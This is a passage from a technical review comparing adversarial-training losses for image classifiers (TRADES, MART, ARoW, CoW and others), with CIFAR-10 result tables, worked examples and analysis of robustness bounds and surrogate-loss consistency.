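They ran TRADES at seven weights from 2 to 8 in the same way. For every weight except 2, at least one ARoW setting had both higher standard accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack. At a weight of 2, TRADES had a standard accuracy of 89.69%, slightly higher than any setting in the ARoW sweep. ARoW's advantage doesn't depend on one favourable choice of λ, but only the ARoW networks used label smoothing in this comparison.

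### Removing label smoothing

Yang and colleagues tested both methods with and without smoothing on WRN-34-10. The figures are averages over three runs, with α = 0.2 where they used smoothing.

| Method | Smoothing | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD-20 accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | no | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| TRADES | yes | 86.83 | 57.75 | 54.76 |
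| ARoW | no | 87.68 | 57.54 | 54.58 |
| ARoW | yes | 88.59 | 58.18 | 54.83 |

Smoothing helped TRADES at least as much as ARoW, although TRADES has no weight that depends on the true-class probability. Yang and colleagues plausibly suggest that both methods benefit because their penalties use class probabilities. The experiment therefore gives no particular support to the idea that ARoW's weight needs calibration.

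The two ARoW rows also differ in their multiplier, which was 7 without smoothing and 6 with it. A lower multiplier raises standard accuracy by itself. The λ sweep includes a network trained with smoothing and a multiplier of 7, which reached 87.90% standard accuracy, 58.63% under PGD-20 and 54.94% under AutoAttack. At that multiplier, smoothing added only 0.2 points of standard accuracy, 1.1 under PGD-20 and 0.4 under AutoAttack.

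When both methods use smoothing, ARoW leads TRADES in the table by 1.8 points of standard accuracy but by only 0.07 points under AutoAttack, less than the standard error of either result. Raising ARoW's multiplier to 9 exchanges some of the extra standard accuracy for robustness, giving 87.24% standard accuracy and 55.22% under AutoAttack, which are 0.4 and 0.5 points above smoothed TRADES. This comparison gives ARoW an advantage, because Yang and colleagues tried seven multipliers for it and only one for smoothed TRADES.

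The amount of smoothing made little difference. On ResNet-18, with a multiplier of 6 and no cut-off, raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 changed standard accuracy from 84.10% to 84.65% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.75% to 50.11%. The cut-off had a larger effect. At α = 0.2, raising τ from 0 to 0.30 increased standard accuracy from 84.52% to 85.88% and reduced AutoAttack accuracy from 49.96% to 48.86%. Lowering λ has a similar effect, which may be why the 2023 loss could omit τ.

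All these differences are small enough for how the models were selected to matter. In the 2022 experiments, Yang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, and also chose α and τ by PGD-10 accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that choosing a checkpoint on the test set inflated PGD-AT's robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, but several of the gaps here are no larger than that.

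## Which examples should carry the penalty

TRADES gives every image the same penalty weight. MART gives more weight to images with poor clean predictions, and ARoW gives more to images with poor predictions under attack. Choosing between these weights requires comparing how they affect particular images and how the trained networks perform, because their derivations don't show which is better.

### Three images under four losses

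The table uses three images from a three-class problem, with the true class listed first. Image A is robust. The network classifies image B correctly until the attack changes the prediction, and it misclassifies image C even when the image is clean. Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with λ = 6 for TRADES, 5 for MART and 3 for ARoW. ARoW's formula doubles λ, so its multiplier is also 6. *TASER* (2026) uses the same values for TRADES and MART. The last three columns give the penalties at these settings.

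| Image | Clean prediction | Attacked prediction | KL | TRADES | MART | ARoW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, robust | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| B, vulnerable | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.373 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 1.57 |
| C, misclassified | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.171 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

For simplicity, all the methods here share the same predictions on attacked inputs. In real training, each method attacks its own network, and MART's attack maximizes a different function from TRADES's.

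TRADES and ARoW penalise B the most, while MART penalises C slightly more than B. The three methods differ most on A. TRADES penalises it about a third as much as B, ARoW a seventh as much and MART a ninth as much.

PGD-AT has no penalty, so comparing all four methods means comparing their whole losses. The next table uses a smoothing share of 0.2 for ARoW.

| Image | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART | ARoW |
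| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| B | 1.20 | 2.60 | 2.68 | 2.14 |
| C | 3.00 | 2.63 | 5.98 | 2.54 |

Image C accounts for about two thirds of the total loss under both PGD-AT and MART, but for less than half under TRADES and ARoW. MART's loss on C is 5.98, of which 5.30 comes from boosted cross-entropy and only 0.68 from the weighted penalty, the part of MART designed for misclassified images.

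An example with a large loss can still have a small effect on the weights. The derivative of the KL part of the TRADES penalty with respect to the attacked image's true-class logit is −1.20 for A, −2.40 for B and −0.90 for C. It is smaller in magnitude for C than for A, although C's penalty is larger. Under ARoW the same derivatives are −0.36, −1.68 and −0.86, so B's is again the largest in magnitude.

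### ARoW relieves robust images

The title of the ARoW paper describes the method as putting more regularisation on less robust samples. At the settings above, ARoW weights the KL divergence more heavily for less robust images than for robust ones, but never more heavily than TRADES does. TRADES multiplies the divergence by 6 for every image, while ARoW multiplies it by 6(1 − p_y(x′)), which is 1.8 for A, 4.2 for B and 5.7 for C. For the same divergence, ARoW therefore penalises a defeated image almost as much as TRADES does and a robust image much less.

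Whether ARoW's penalty is larger than TRADES's depends on λ. Yang and colleagues used λ = 6 for TRADES on both CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. For ARoW, they used 4 on CIFAR-100 and 6 on Fashion-MNIST. With these values, ARoW's penalty is larger when the true class has a probability below 0.25 on an attacked CIFAR-100 image, or below 0.50 on an attacked Fashion-MNIST image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ARoW reached its best robust accuracy at λ = 5, where the threshold is 0.40.

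If lightening the penalty on easy images is what helps, a network trained with ARoW should stay robust on those images and become more robust on the others. Yang and colleagues sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into four groups by the probability that a PGD-AT network assigned to the true class under attack. They then counted how many images in each group a TRADES network and an ARoW network classified correctly under PGD-10.

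| True-class probability under attack | TRADES | ARoW | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | +40 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | +63 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | +58 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | +5 |

The results for the top group fit the prediction. ARoW gives a training image at 0.7 a multiplier of 1.8, less than a third of what TRADES applies, and gives more robust images even less. Yet the ARoW network was as robust on this group as the TRADES network, so the heavier penalty on robust images apparently didn't improve robustness there.

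Yang and colleagues attribute the gains in the weaker groups to the stronger regularisation of less robust samples. But if these networks used λ = 3, as in the main experiments, ARoW didn't regularise those samples more than TRADES did in absolute terms. A better explanation may be that the network uses the same parameters for all images, so reducing the penalty on the robust ones leaves it freer to fit the rest. The experiment can't confirm this, partly because the groups consist of test images, while the penalty was applied to training images.

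Of the 166 additional robust images, 121 came from the two middle groups and 40 from the weakest group. The weakest group had the largest percentage gain, 12.6%, because so few of its images were robust to begin with.

A second count compares ARoW with MART, this time under AutoAttack.

| True-class probability under attack | MART | ARoW | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | 150 | 148 | −2 |
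| 0.3 to 0.5 | 729 | 865 | +136 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 962 | 984 | +22 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,515 | 3,530 | +15 |

ARoW has no advantage in the weakest group here, and nearly all of its gain comes from images that the attack only just defeats. ARoW also has far fewer robust images in the weakest group under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack, than under PGD-10 (148 compared with 357). Yang and colleagues don't give TRADES's count under AutoAttack, so it is unclear how much of the gain of 40 would remain.

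The MART column adds up to 5,356 images, or 53.6%, but the paper's main results give MART 51.8% under AutoAttack. The counts may come from a different network or a weaker version of the attack. ARoW's column adds up to 55.3%, close to its reported 55.2%, so the counts probably understate ARoW's lead over MART.

### Accuracy by class

Robustness varies widely between classes. In CIFAR-10, cats are the hardest and cars are among the easiest. A method that helps less robust images should therefore narrow the gap between classes, and ARoW did. Yang and colleagues compared it with TRADES and with HAT, a variant of TRADES that adds helper examples to keep the margins from growing too large. All figures are percentages, and the spread is the standard deviation across classes.

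| Measure | TRADES | HAT | ARoW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard accuracy, all classes | 85.69 | 86.74 | 87.58 |
| Standard accuracy, worst class | 67.10 | 65.40 | 74.51 |
| Standard accuracy, spread | 9.27 | 11.12 | 7.11 |
| PGD-10 accuracy, all classes | 57.38 | 57.92 | 59.32 |
| PGD-10 accuracy, worst class | 27.10 | 24.20 | 31.05 |
| PGD-10 accuracy, spread | 16.97 | 18.26 | 15.67 |

ARoW's standard accuracy was 7.4 points higher than TRADES's on the worst class and 1.9 points higher on average across classes. HAT also raised the average but lowered worst-class accuracy, so a better average doesn't always help the hardest class.

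The results for individual classes are more mixed. Under PGD-20, robust accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points each on cats, birds and deer. The largest gain was 7.8 points on ships, an easy class. Yang and colleagues list dogs among the difficult classes that ARoW helps, but robust accuracy on dogs fell from 48.6% to 47.2%. It also fell by 4.2 points on frogs.

Relief doesn't directly explain the 9.2-point rise in standard accuracy for cats, because cat images are seldom robust and so get less relief than most. Label smoothing may have contributed, since the TRADES network's accuracy of 85.69% is close to what TRADES reaches without smoothing. Yang and colleagues describe the improvement in fairness as an unexpected by-product.

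### CoW, the reverse of MART

CoW multiplies the KL divergence by 2λ · p_y(x), whereas MART multiplies it by λ(1 − p_y(x)). Yang and colleagues ran CoW with λ = 4, so 2λ = 8. At that setting, the penalties for the three images would be 0.88, 2.09 and 0.27. CoW penalises the robust image four times as much as ARoW does, and the misclassified image less than a third as much.

On WRN-34-10, CoW reached 88.53% standard accuracy, compared with 83.17% for MART. Under APGD-DLR, the AutoAttack component that maximises the difference of logits ratio, CoW reached 54.79% and MART 51.87%. Yang and colleagues infer that MART's weight is probably suboptimal. But the comparison doesn't isolate the weight, because CoW also uses smoothed cross-entropy on clean examples, while MART uses boosted cross-entropy on attacked ones. MART also needed a different setting for weight decay, the penalty on large network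 parameters.

ARoW is a better comparison for CoW because both use a smoothed loss on the clean image. ARoW's standard accuracy was 87.65%, 0.9 points lower than CoW's, and its accuracy under APGD-DLR was 55.17%, 0.4 points higher. The two weights treat images A and C very differently, but both penalise B heavily, and their results were nearly the same. This suggests that the treatment of vulnerable images matters most, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that separately.

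They also counted the images that withstood AutoAttack after sorting the test set by the PGD-AT network's true-class probability on clean images.

| True-class probability on the clean image | MART | CoW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 78 | 59 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 322 | 346 |
| Above 0.7 | 4,958 | 5,072 |

MART did better in one group, the images with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, which it weights more heavily. But the two lower groups together supplied only 78 of MART's 5,358 robust images. An image that the network mislabels when clean can't count as robust, so making its wrong label more stable has no direct benefit. The penalty on such an image can only help through its effect on other images, which the counts by group don't measure.

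MART can have lower clean accuracy than TRADES and still be more robust. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), training all the network's parameters with MART gave 75.9% clean accuracy and 44.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 86.2% and 41.4% for TRADES. When training changed only a small share of the parameters, MART lost much more robustness than TRADES. The paper attributes this to MART's reliance on reweighting individual examples, which is a plausible guess, but boosted cross-entropy could be responsible instead.

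### The gap in CoW's bound

The theorem behind CoW is

R_rob(θ) ≤ R_nat(θ) + 2 · E [ 1{F(x) ≠ F(z)} · p_y(x) ]

where z is again an allowed input that changes the predicted label if one exists. The proof has three steps:

1. The boundary risk is the probability that F(x) = y and F(z) ≠ F(x).
2. The proof replaces F(x) = y with p_y(x) > 1/2.
3. It replaces that condition with 2p_y(x), which is greater than 1 whenever the condition holds.

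The second step is valid with two classes, apart from ties, but can fail with three or more. A network that gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 predicts the first, even though its probability is below one half. Suppose the network gives these probabilities for every clean image, its prediction is always correct, and an attack can always change it. The natural risk is then 0 and the robust risk is 1, but the right side of the theorem is 2 · 0.40 = 0.80, so the stated bound is false in this case.

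Replacing the factor of 2 with C, the number of classes, makes the bound true, because the most probable class has a probability of at least 1/C. For CIFAR-10 that factor is 10, which makes the bound much looser. Training would not change, because the user can absorb any constant into λ. ARoW's bound doesn't have this problem because it relies on the opposite implication, that a wrongly predicted image has a true-class probability of at most 1/2, which is true for any number of classes.

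### Weighting the cross-entropy itself

MART and ARoW apply per-image weights only to the penalty. Other methods weight the cross-entropy on the attacked image, so an image with a low weight has little influence on training. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that GAIR-AT, which gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies after fewer PGD steps, gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. The trained network was more robust than PGD-AT against PGD but less robust against the CW attack.

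They attribute the failure to how the vulnerable images were chosen. The 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW. Weighting images by their vulnerability to one attack may therefore give too little weight to images that are vulnerable to another.

Their own method, LRAT, divides the weight within each image instead of between images. With a single attack, it gives the attacked version a weight of α(1 − p_y(x′))^β and the clean version the rest of a fixed total. If α, β and the total all equal 1, the attacked version of image A gets 0.3 and the clean version 0.7. For image B, the attacked version gets 0.7 and the clean version 0.3. With these settings, LRAT applies to cross-entropy the same weight that ARoW used two years later. On a ResNet-18, LRAT gained 1.9 points over PGD-AT under PGD and 0.8 under CW, but the difference under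 AutoAttack was only 0.03 points. On a larger network, LRAT did slightly worse than PGD-AT under AutoAttack.

ARoW's weight also depends on which attacked input PGD finds, so it could be wrong for an image in the same way. The effect should be milder, because ARoW keeps the clean cross-entropy at full strength for every image. MART keeps the boosted cross-entropy at full strength and computes its weight from the clean prediction, which the attack doesn't affect.

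Other ways of weighting the cross-entropy have a mixed record. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) lists accuracy under AutoAttack for WRN-34-10. MAIL, which weights images by their probability margin, reached 43.3%. EWAT, which gives more weight to images with uncertain predictions, reached 51.6%. PGD-AT with weight averaging, which doesn't use example weights, reached 52.7%.

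AI agents have also begun to design such losses. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, asked five models to improve on baselines that included PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. Qwen 3.6 Plus proposed

CE(p(x), y) + w · CE(p(x′), y) + 6w · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), with w = 1 − p_y(x′)

The KL part has the same multiplier as ARoW at λ = 3. The second term explicitly adds the cross-entropy that ARoW contains only if gradients flow through its weight. For image B, its coefficient is almost the same in both losses, 0.70 here and 0.67 in ARoW. For image C, it is 0.95 here and 0.05 in ARoW, so the new loss pushes a confident mistake towards the right label much harder. The new loss was the best of the five agents' losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but the worst on MNIST. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the weight helps on harder problems and destabilises an easy one. They didn't test the weight separately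 from the other changes, so their results only weakly support ARoW's choice.

### Doubts about pressing on hard images

MART and ARoW both give more emphasis to images that the network handles badly, but two recent papers dispute that these images need it. Wang and Liu trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT and measured how far PGD-20 moved the logits of each test image. The logits moved less for images that the network misclassified under attack than for those it still classified correctly. They conclude that training has already made the logits of the misclassified images stable enough, and that the decision boundary is in the wrong place for these images.

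Another possible explanation is that the images the attack causes the network to misclassify start near the decision boundary, where a small change in the prediction is enough to flip the label. Images classified with confidence can stay correctly classified even when their predictions change more. The smaller change in the misclassified images' predictions therefore doesn't show that the network has learned those images too well, but it does suggest that making the predictions even more stable may not be the best way to correct them.

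Wang and Liu's remedy, RPAT, does not weight examples. It trains the model to change its logits in proportion to the perturbation as the input moves from the clean image to the attacked one. On CIFAR-10, it raised PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 48.0%, but TRADES's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 47.5%.

The other, more direct challenge comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026). In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, they ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training. They then removed 10,000 of the 50,000 images and compared PGD-AT's results under adaptive auto attack, a strong attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack.

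| Images removed | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Removing the easiest lowered it by 2.1, even though a method like MART would give them almost no penalty. Removing more than about a fifth of the images, hardest first, began to reduce robustness again.

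Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to memorisation. The network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, but about 0% when it was trained only on the other 45,000. What it learned from the other images therefore did not generalise to the hardest ones. This did not happen with easy images.

This seems to contradict the subset experiment behind MART, in which robustness fell sharply when misclassified images were not attacked. But the MART experiment kept the clean versions of those images in the training set, while Lee and colleagues removed the images completely. Both results could be right if hard images mainly contain patterns that an attacker can alter. Training on the clean versions would then teach the network to rely on those patterns, which removing the images would avoid.

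Another experiment by Lee and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images or only the 10,000 easiest. Ordinary training reached 77.6% standard accuracy with the hardest images, almost as high as with the easiest. PGD-AT reached 39.6% robust accuracy with the easiest images but 8.7% with the hardest, below the 10% expected from guessing.

Their objection applies more to pressure towards the label than to a stability penalty. On image C, that pressure makes up almost 90% of MART's loss. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images but smooth their labels, more for harder images and not at all for the easiest. This raised accuracy under adaptive auto attack from 51.8% to 54.0% for PGD-AT and from 54.1% to 55.2% for TRADES. Applying the same average amount of smoothing equally to all images made almost no difference to either method.

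*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports that adjusting the softness of each class's labels left a smaller gap between training and test error than giving the classes different weights. Softer labels for hard images also raised MART's accuracy under adaptive auto attack from 52.2% to 53.2%, with almost no change in standard accuracy.

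## How far the theory covers the losses that are trained

TRADES, MART and ARoW all derive from statements about 0-1 errors under a perfect attack. Training replaces the errors with differentiable functions and the perfect attack with PGD, and either replacement can break the guarantee. Even if both preserved it, minimizing the surrogate loss might not minimize the robust risk.

### The KL penalty and the label change

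In TRADES and ARoW, the KL penalty replaces the indicator 1{F(x) ≠ F(x′)}, which equals 1 when the attack changes the predicted label. To bound this indicator, the penalty must stay above some fixed positive number whenever the predicted label changes. The multiplier λ could then scale that number up to 1.

The KL divergence has no such minimum. Suppose a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 on the clean input and 0.49 and 0.51 under attack. The label changes, but the divergence is only

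0.51 · log(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 · log(0.49/0.51) = 0.0008

It would take λ = 1,250 to raise this to 1. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, it would take about 125,000.

Yang and colleagues concede that, for this reason, ARoW's loss is not an upper bound on the robust risk. They use the KL divergence to keep ARoW close to TRADES, and they suggest looking for a better surrogate. Zhang and colleagues describe both the multi-class form of TRADES and its approximate inner maximisation as heuristics.

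The two-class penalty in the TRADES theorem doesn't have this problem. In the example, the two scores are 0.04 and −0.04, so their product is negative and the logistic penalty is 1.001 at c = 1. The cross-entropy between the two predictions, which Zhang and colleagues use in their multi-class formula, would also work, because it is at least 0.69 whenever the label changes. Here it is 0.694, and nearly all of that is the entropy of the clean prediction, which the KL divergence leaves out. Adding the entropy back to the KL divergence would restore the bound, but it would also push the network towards confident predictions on images that are already stable.

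The KL penalty is weak only where the clean prediction is uncertain, and there the clean cross-entropy is usually high. The two terms of TRADES therefore give a bound together that the penalty doesn't give alone. Suppose the true class has a probability p above 1/2 on the clean image, and some allowed perturbation changes the label. The true class then has a probability of at most 1/2 on the perturbed image, so the largest KL divergence is at least

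log 2 + p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

The table adds this minimum to the clean cross-entropy at λ = 6.

| Clean probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Smallest possible KL | Smallest possible TRADES loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.010 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.082 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.368 | 2.31 |

The sum is lowest near p = 0.57. If p is 1/2 or less, the cross-entropy alone is at least 0.69. Every image with a robust error therefore has a TRADES loss of at least 0.62, for any number of classes, and

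R_rob(θ) ≤ (1/0.62) · E [ −log p_y(x) + 6 · max over x′ in B(x, ε) of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) ]

This is almost as good as the PGD-AT bound, which divides by 0.69. Like that bound, it needs the exact maximum, and it is useless when the average loss is above the divisor.

### What an imperfect attack leaves out

The PGD-AT bound applies to the highest cross-entropy in B(x, ε), but training uses the cross-entropy at the input that PGD returns. Suppose PGD returns a version of the cat photograph with a cat probability of 0.70 and misses another version with probabilities of 0.40 for cat and 0.50 for dog. The trained loss is 0.36, and dividing it by 0.69 gives 0.51, which is below the image's robust error of 1. The trained loss therefore bounds the error rate under the training attack, but not the robust risk.

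Such misses occur in practice. Yang and colleagues attacked a MART network with the components of AutoAttack. The network classified 56.3% of the test images correctly under APGD on the cross-entropy, but 51.3% under FAB, so the cross-entropy attack missed an adversarial example that FAB found for at least 5% of the images.

Some training methods instead compute a guaranteed upper bound on the inner maximum, which would close this gap, but in 2019 their accuracy was much lower. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues trained this way in 2018 had 27.1% standard accuracy and 23.5% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 84.9% and 56.6% for TRADES.

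A further problem with ARoW is that its theorem requires an input z that changes the label, but its usual attack maximises the KL divergence. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.90 on the clean image, 0.999999 at one nearby input and 0.40 at another. The divergences are 1.06 and 0.55, so even a perfect KL attack would return the first input, where the network is more confident in the right answer, instead of the second, where the label changes.

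TRADES still has a large penalty there, but ARoW multiplies the divergence by one minus the true-class probability, or 0.000001, so its penalty almost disappears even though an adversarial example exists. Such extreme confidence is probably rare in adversarially trained networks, but because it is possible, ARoW with a KL attack has no general bound like the one for TRADES.

A perfect cross-entropy attack would return the second input, so the argument used for TRADES would then also work for ARoW. If the clean loss is ordinary cross-entropy and λ = 3, the loss on an image with a robust error is at least 0.56. With label smoothing, ten classes and α = 0.2, the smoothed loss is never below 0.87, even on a perfectly robust image. After subtracting 0.87, the smallest loss on an image with a robust error is about 0.17. The cross-entropy attack that Yang and colleagues adopted on CIFAR-100 for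 stability therefore also has better theoretical support.

### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and the defender should not optimise the same surrogate. With 0-1 errors, adversarial training is a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to raise the quantity that the defender tries to lower. The defender can safely minimise an upper bound on this quantity, because no error can remain once the bound is low enough, but the attacker can't safely maximise the same bound, because raising it need not cause an error.

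They propose that the attacker maximise the gap between the strongest wrong logit and the true one:

max over k ≠ y of z_k(x′) − z_y(x′)

Except in ties, the gap is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. So if any allowed perturbation causes a misclassification, the one with the largest gap does too. The defender then minimises cross-entropy at that perturbed input rather than the gap, so the two players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

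This is the idea behind BETA-AT, which largely avoided the robust overfitting of PGD-AT.

The usual practice has a reasonable defence. With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^gap), so both attacks choose the same input. With C classes, the true class can't be the most probable if its probability is below 1/C. A perfect cross-entropy attack can therefore miss an adversarial example only if the highest loss is between log 2 and log C (0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes). The example by Robey and colleagues has a loss of 2.21, near the top of that range.

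This range isn't negligible for current networks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity report that a targeted logit loss lowered measured robust accuracy by three points. An error of that size matters in an evaluation, so the argument for using a different attack objective in evaluations is strong. The argument is weaker for training, because BETA-AT's best checkpoint was no more robust than PGD-AT's, despite the extra attacks.

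MART and ARoW aren't zero-sum either, because their attacks don't maximise the full training loss. MART's attack objective omits the margin term and the KL penalty, and ARoW's omits the weight on its penalty. The attacks don't maximise the logit gap either.

### Consistency and calibration

The bounds above show that a loss near zero is sufficient for robustness. They don't show that the classifier with the lowest achievable loss also has the lowest achievable robust risk. A loss with this property is called consistent.

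To define it precisely, take two classes, a score f(x) and a margin loss φ, such as the logistic loss. The attacked margin loss is

R_φ,ε(f) = E [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of φ(y · f(x′)) ]

For the logistic loss, this is two-class PGD-AT with a perfect attack. The loss φ is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose R_φ,ε approaches its lowest possible value also has robust risk approaching its lowest possible value.

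Calibration is the same requirement for a single input, whose class is positive with probability η. In ordinary classification with no restriction on f, the two properties are equivalent, so a condition on single inputs was enough in the TRADES theory. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that this equivalence fails when there is an attacker, because the score at one input then affects the loss of its neighbours. Calibration is still necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient.

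*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts a simple counterexample from Meunier and colleagues. All inputs lie in a ball of radius R, and the attack radius is 2R, so the attacker can move any input to any other. The labels are fair coin tosses. A classifier that always predicts the same class achieves the best possible robust risk, 1/2.

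Let f_n(x) be 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. Whatever the true label, the attacker can reach a point with the wrong sign, so the robust risk is 1. But the attacked logistic loss is log(1 + e^(1/n)), which is 0.698 for n = 100 and approaches 0.693 as n grows. No classifier can get below 0.693 here, so the surrogate loss approaches its minimum while the robust risk stays at 1.

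The example works for every convex loss, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is then never less than φ(0). On an ambiguous input, a score of zero is therefore optimal, and tiny scores of either sign cost almost nothing extra. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only obstacle. A continuous, nonnegative, non-increasing loss that falls to zero for large margins is adversarially consistent exactly when

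inf over α of [ φ(α) + φ(−α) ] / 2 < φ(0)

The ρ-margin loss, for example, satisfies this condition. It is 1 for margins of zero or less and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ. When both labels are equally likely, a score of zero gives a loss of 1, while a score of ρ or −ρ gives an average loss of 1/2, so minimizing the loss favors choosing a label. However, the loss is flat for every negative margin, so gradient descent gets no signal from an input whose worst-case margin is negative. Cross-entropy gives the strongest signal there, which is a good practical reason to keep using it.

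### How the negative results developed

The first of these results, in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), covered only linear classifiers. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama scaled the weights to length 1 and used Euclidean distance, so the best attack lowers the margin by exactly the attack radius γ. A robust classifier must then keep its scores outside the strip from −γ to γ. They proved that no convex margin loss is calibrated in this setting, because on nearly ambiguous inputs such a loss favours scores inside the strip.

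Bao and colleagues also stated that calibration implies consistency, which is false in general. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous margin loss is consistent for linear classifiers. This doesn't contradict the later positive result of Frank and Niles-Weed, because they allow any measurable function as the classifier.

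Awasthi and colleagues also proved that attacked convex losses aren't calibrated for networks with one layer of ReLUs. They suggest that this may explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than clean accuracy in practice. Their explanation seems speculative, since the proof concerns ambiguous inputs and most CIFAR-10 photographs have a clear correct label.

Meunier and colleagues object to the 0-1 loss used in the earlier results because it counts a score of exactly zero as wrong for both classes. Under that definition, convex losses are inconsistent even without an attacker. If an input's label is a fair coin toss, a score of zero minimises the convex loss but gives an error of 1 instead of 1/2. When they use a loss that assigns zero to one of the classes, they still find that no convex margin loss is adversarially calibrated, so the main negative result holds.

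Calibration also seems a poor guide to performance. Bao and colleagues compared two calibrated losses (ramp and sigmoid) with two convex losses (hinge and logistic) on nine pairs of MNIST digits, each pairing 0 with another digit. The average robust error was 10.3% for ramp, 11.4% for hinge, 13.0% for sigmoid and 28.6% for logistic. The calibrated sigmoid loss did worse than the uncalibrated hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs.

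### When convex losses are consistent

Convex losses can still be adversarially consistent on some kinds of data. Meunier and colleagues prove that any margin loss that is calibrated in ordinary classification is adversarially consistent if some classifier has a robust risk of zero. For cross-entropy, this is because such a classifier's scores can be made arbitrarily large, so the lowest possible attacked loss is zero. The robust risk is at most the attacked loss divided by 0.69, so it approaches zero whenever the loss does.

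This argument also works for ten classes and, with the divisor of 0.62, for TRADES at λ = 6 with a perfect attack. The assumption is plausible for photographs at a radius of 8/255 because, as Raghunathan and colleagues point out, people can still recognise the altered images.

A weaker condition, Massart's noise condition, limits label noise by keeping the probability of the positive class at least some fixed distance from 1/2. Bao and colleagues show that the hinge loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under this condition. The logistic loss requires the probability of the more probable class to exceed a threshold, which is 0.525 for an attack radius of 0.1. In one of their simulations, the hinge loss came close to the lowest robust risk even though the data violated Massart's condition, so a more general condition may exist.

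Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the coin-toss counterexample atypical. For data with a probability density, the paper shows that a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also adversarially consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust risk is unique up to degeneracy. There can be several optimal classifiers, as long as any compromise between two of them is also optimal. With the coin tosses, always predicting positive and always predicting negative are both optimal, but a compromise between them can have a robust risk of 1.

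Frank also bounds how fast the robust risk approaches its minimum. For the ρ-margin loss, if the excess loss is 0.01, the excess robust risk is at most 0.02 on any distribution. For convex losses, the rate depends on the distribution, and it is unknown whether these bounds are the best possible.

All of these results assume unlimited data, so consistency does not rule out robust overfitting. The results for unrestricted classifiers also assume that training can reach any measurable function.

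### Which results apply to TRADES

The theorems on consistency and calibration concern a single margin loss. Bao and colleagues evaluate this loss at the clean input, while the later papers mostly evaluate it at the attacked input. The theorems apply most directly to two-class PGD-AT. None covers a loss with a separate stability penalty, so they do not apply to TRADES, MART or ARoW.

The coin-toss example, however, shows directly that TRADES with a KL penalty isn't consistent for every distribution either. With scores of ±1/n, the clean cross-entropy approaches its minimum of 0.693 as n grows, and the KL penalty approaches zero because the two predictions are almost equal. The total loss therefore approaches its lowest possible value while the robust risk stays at 1.

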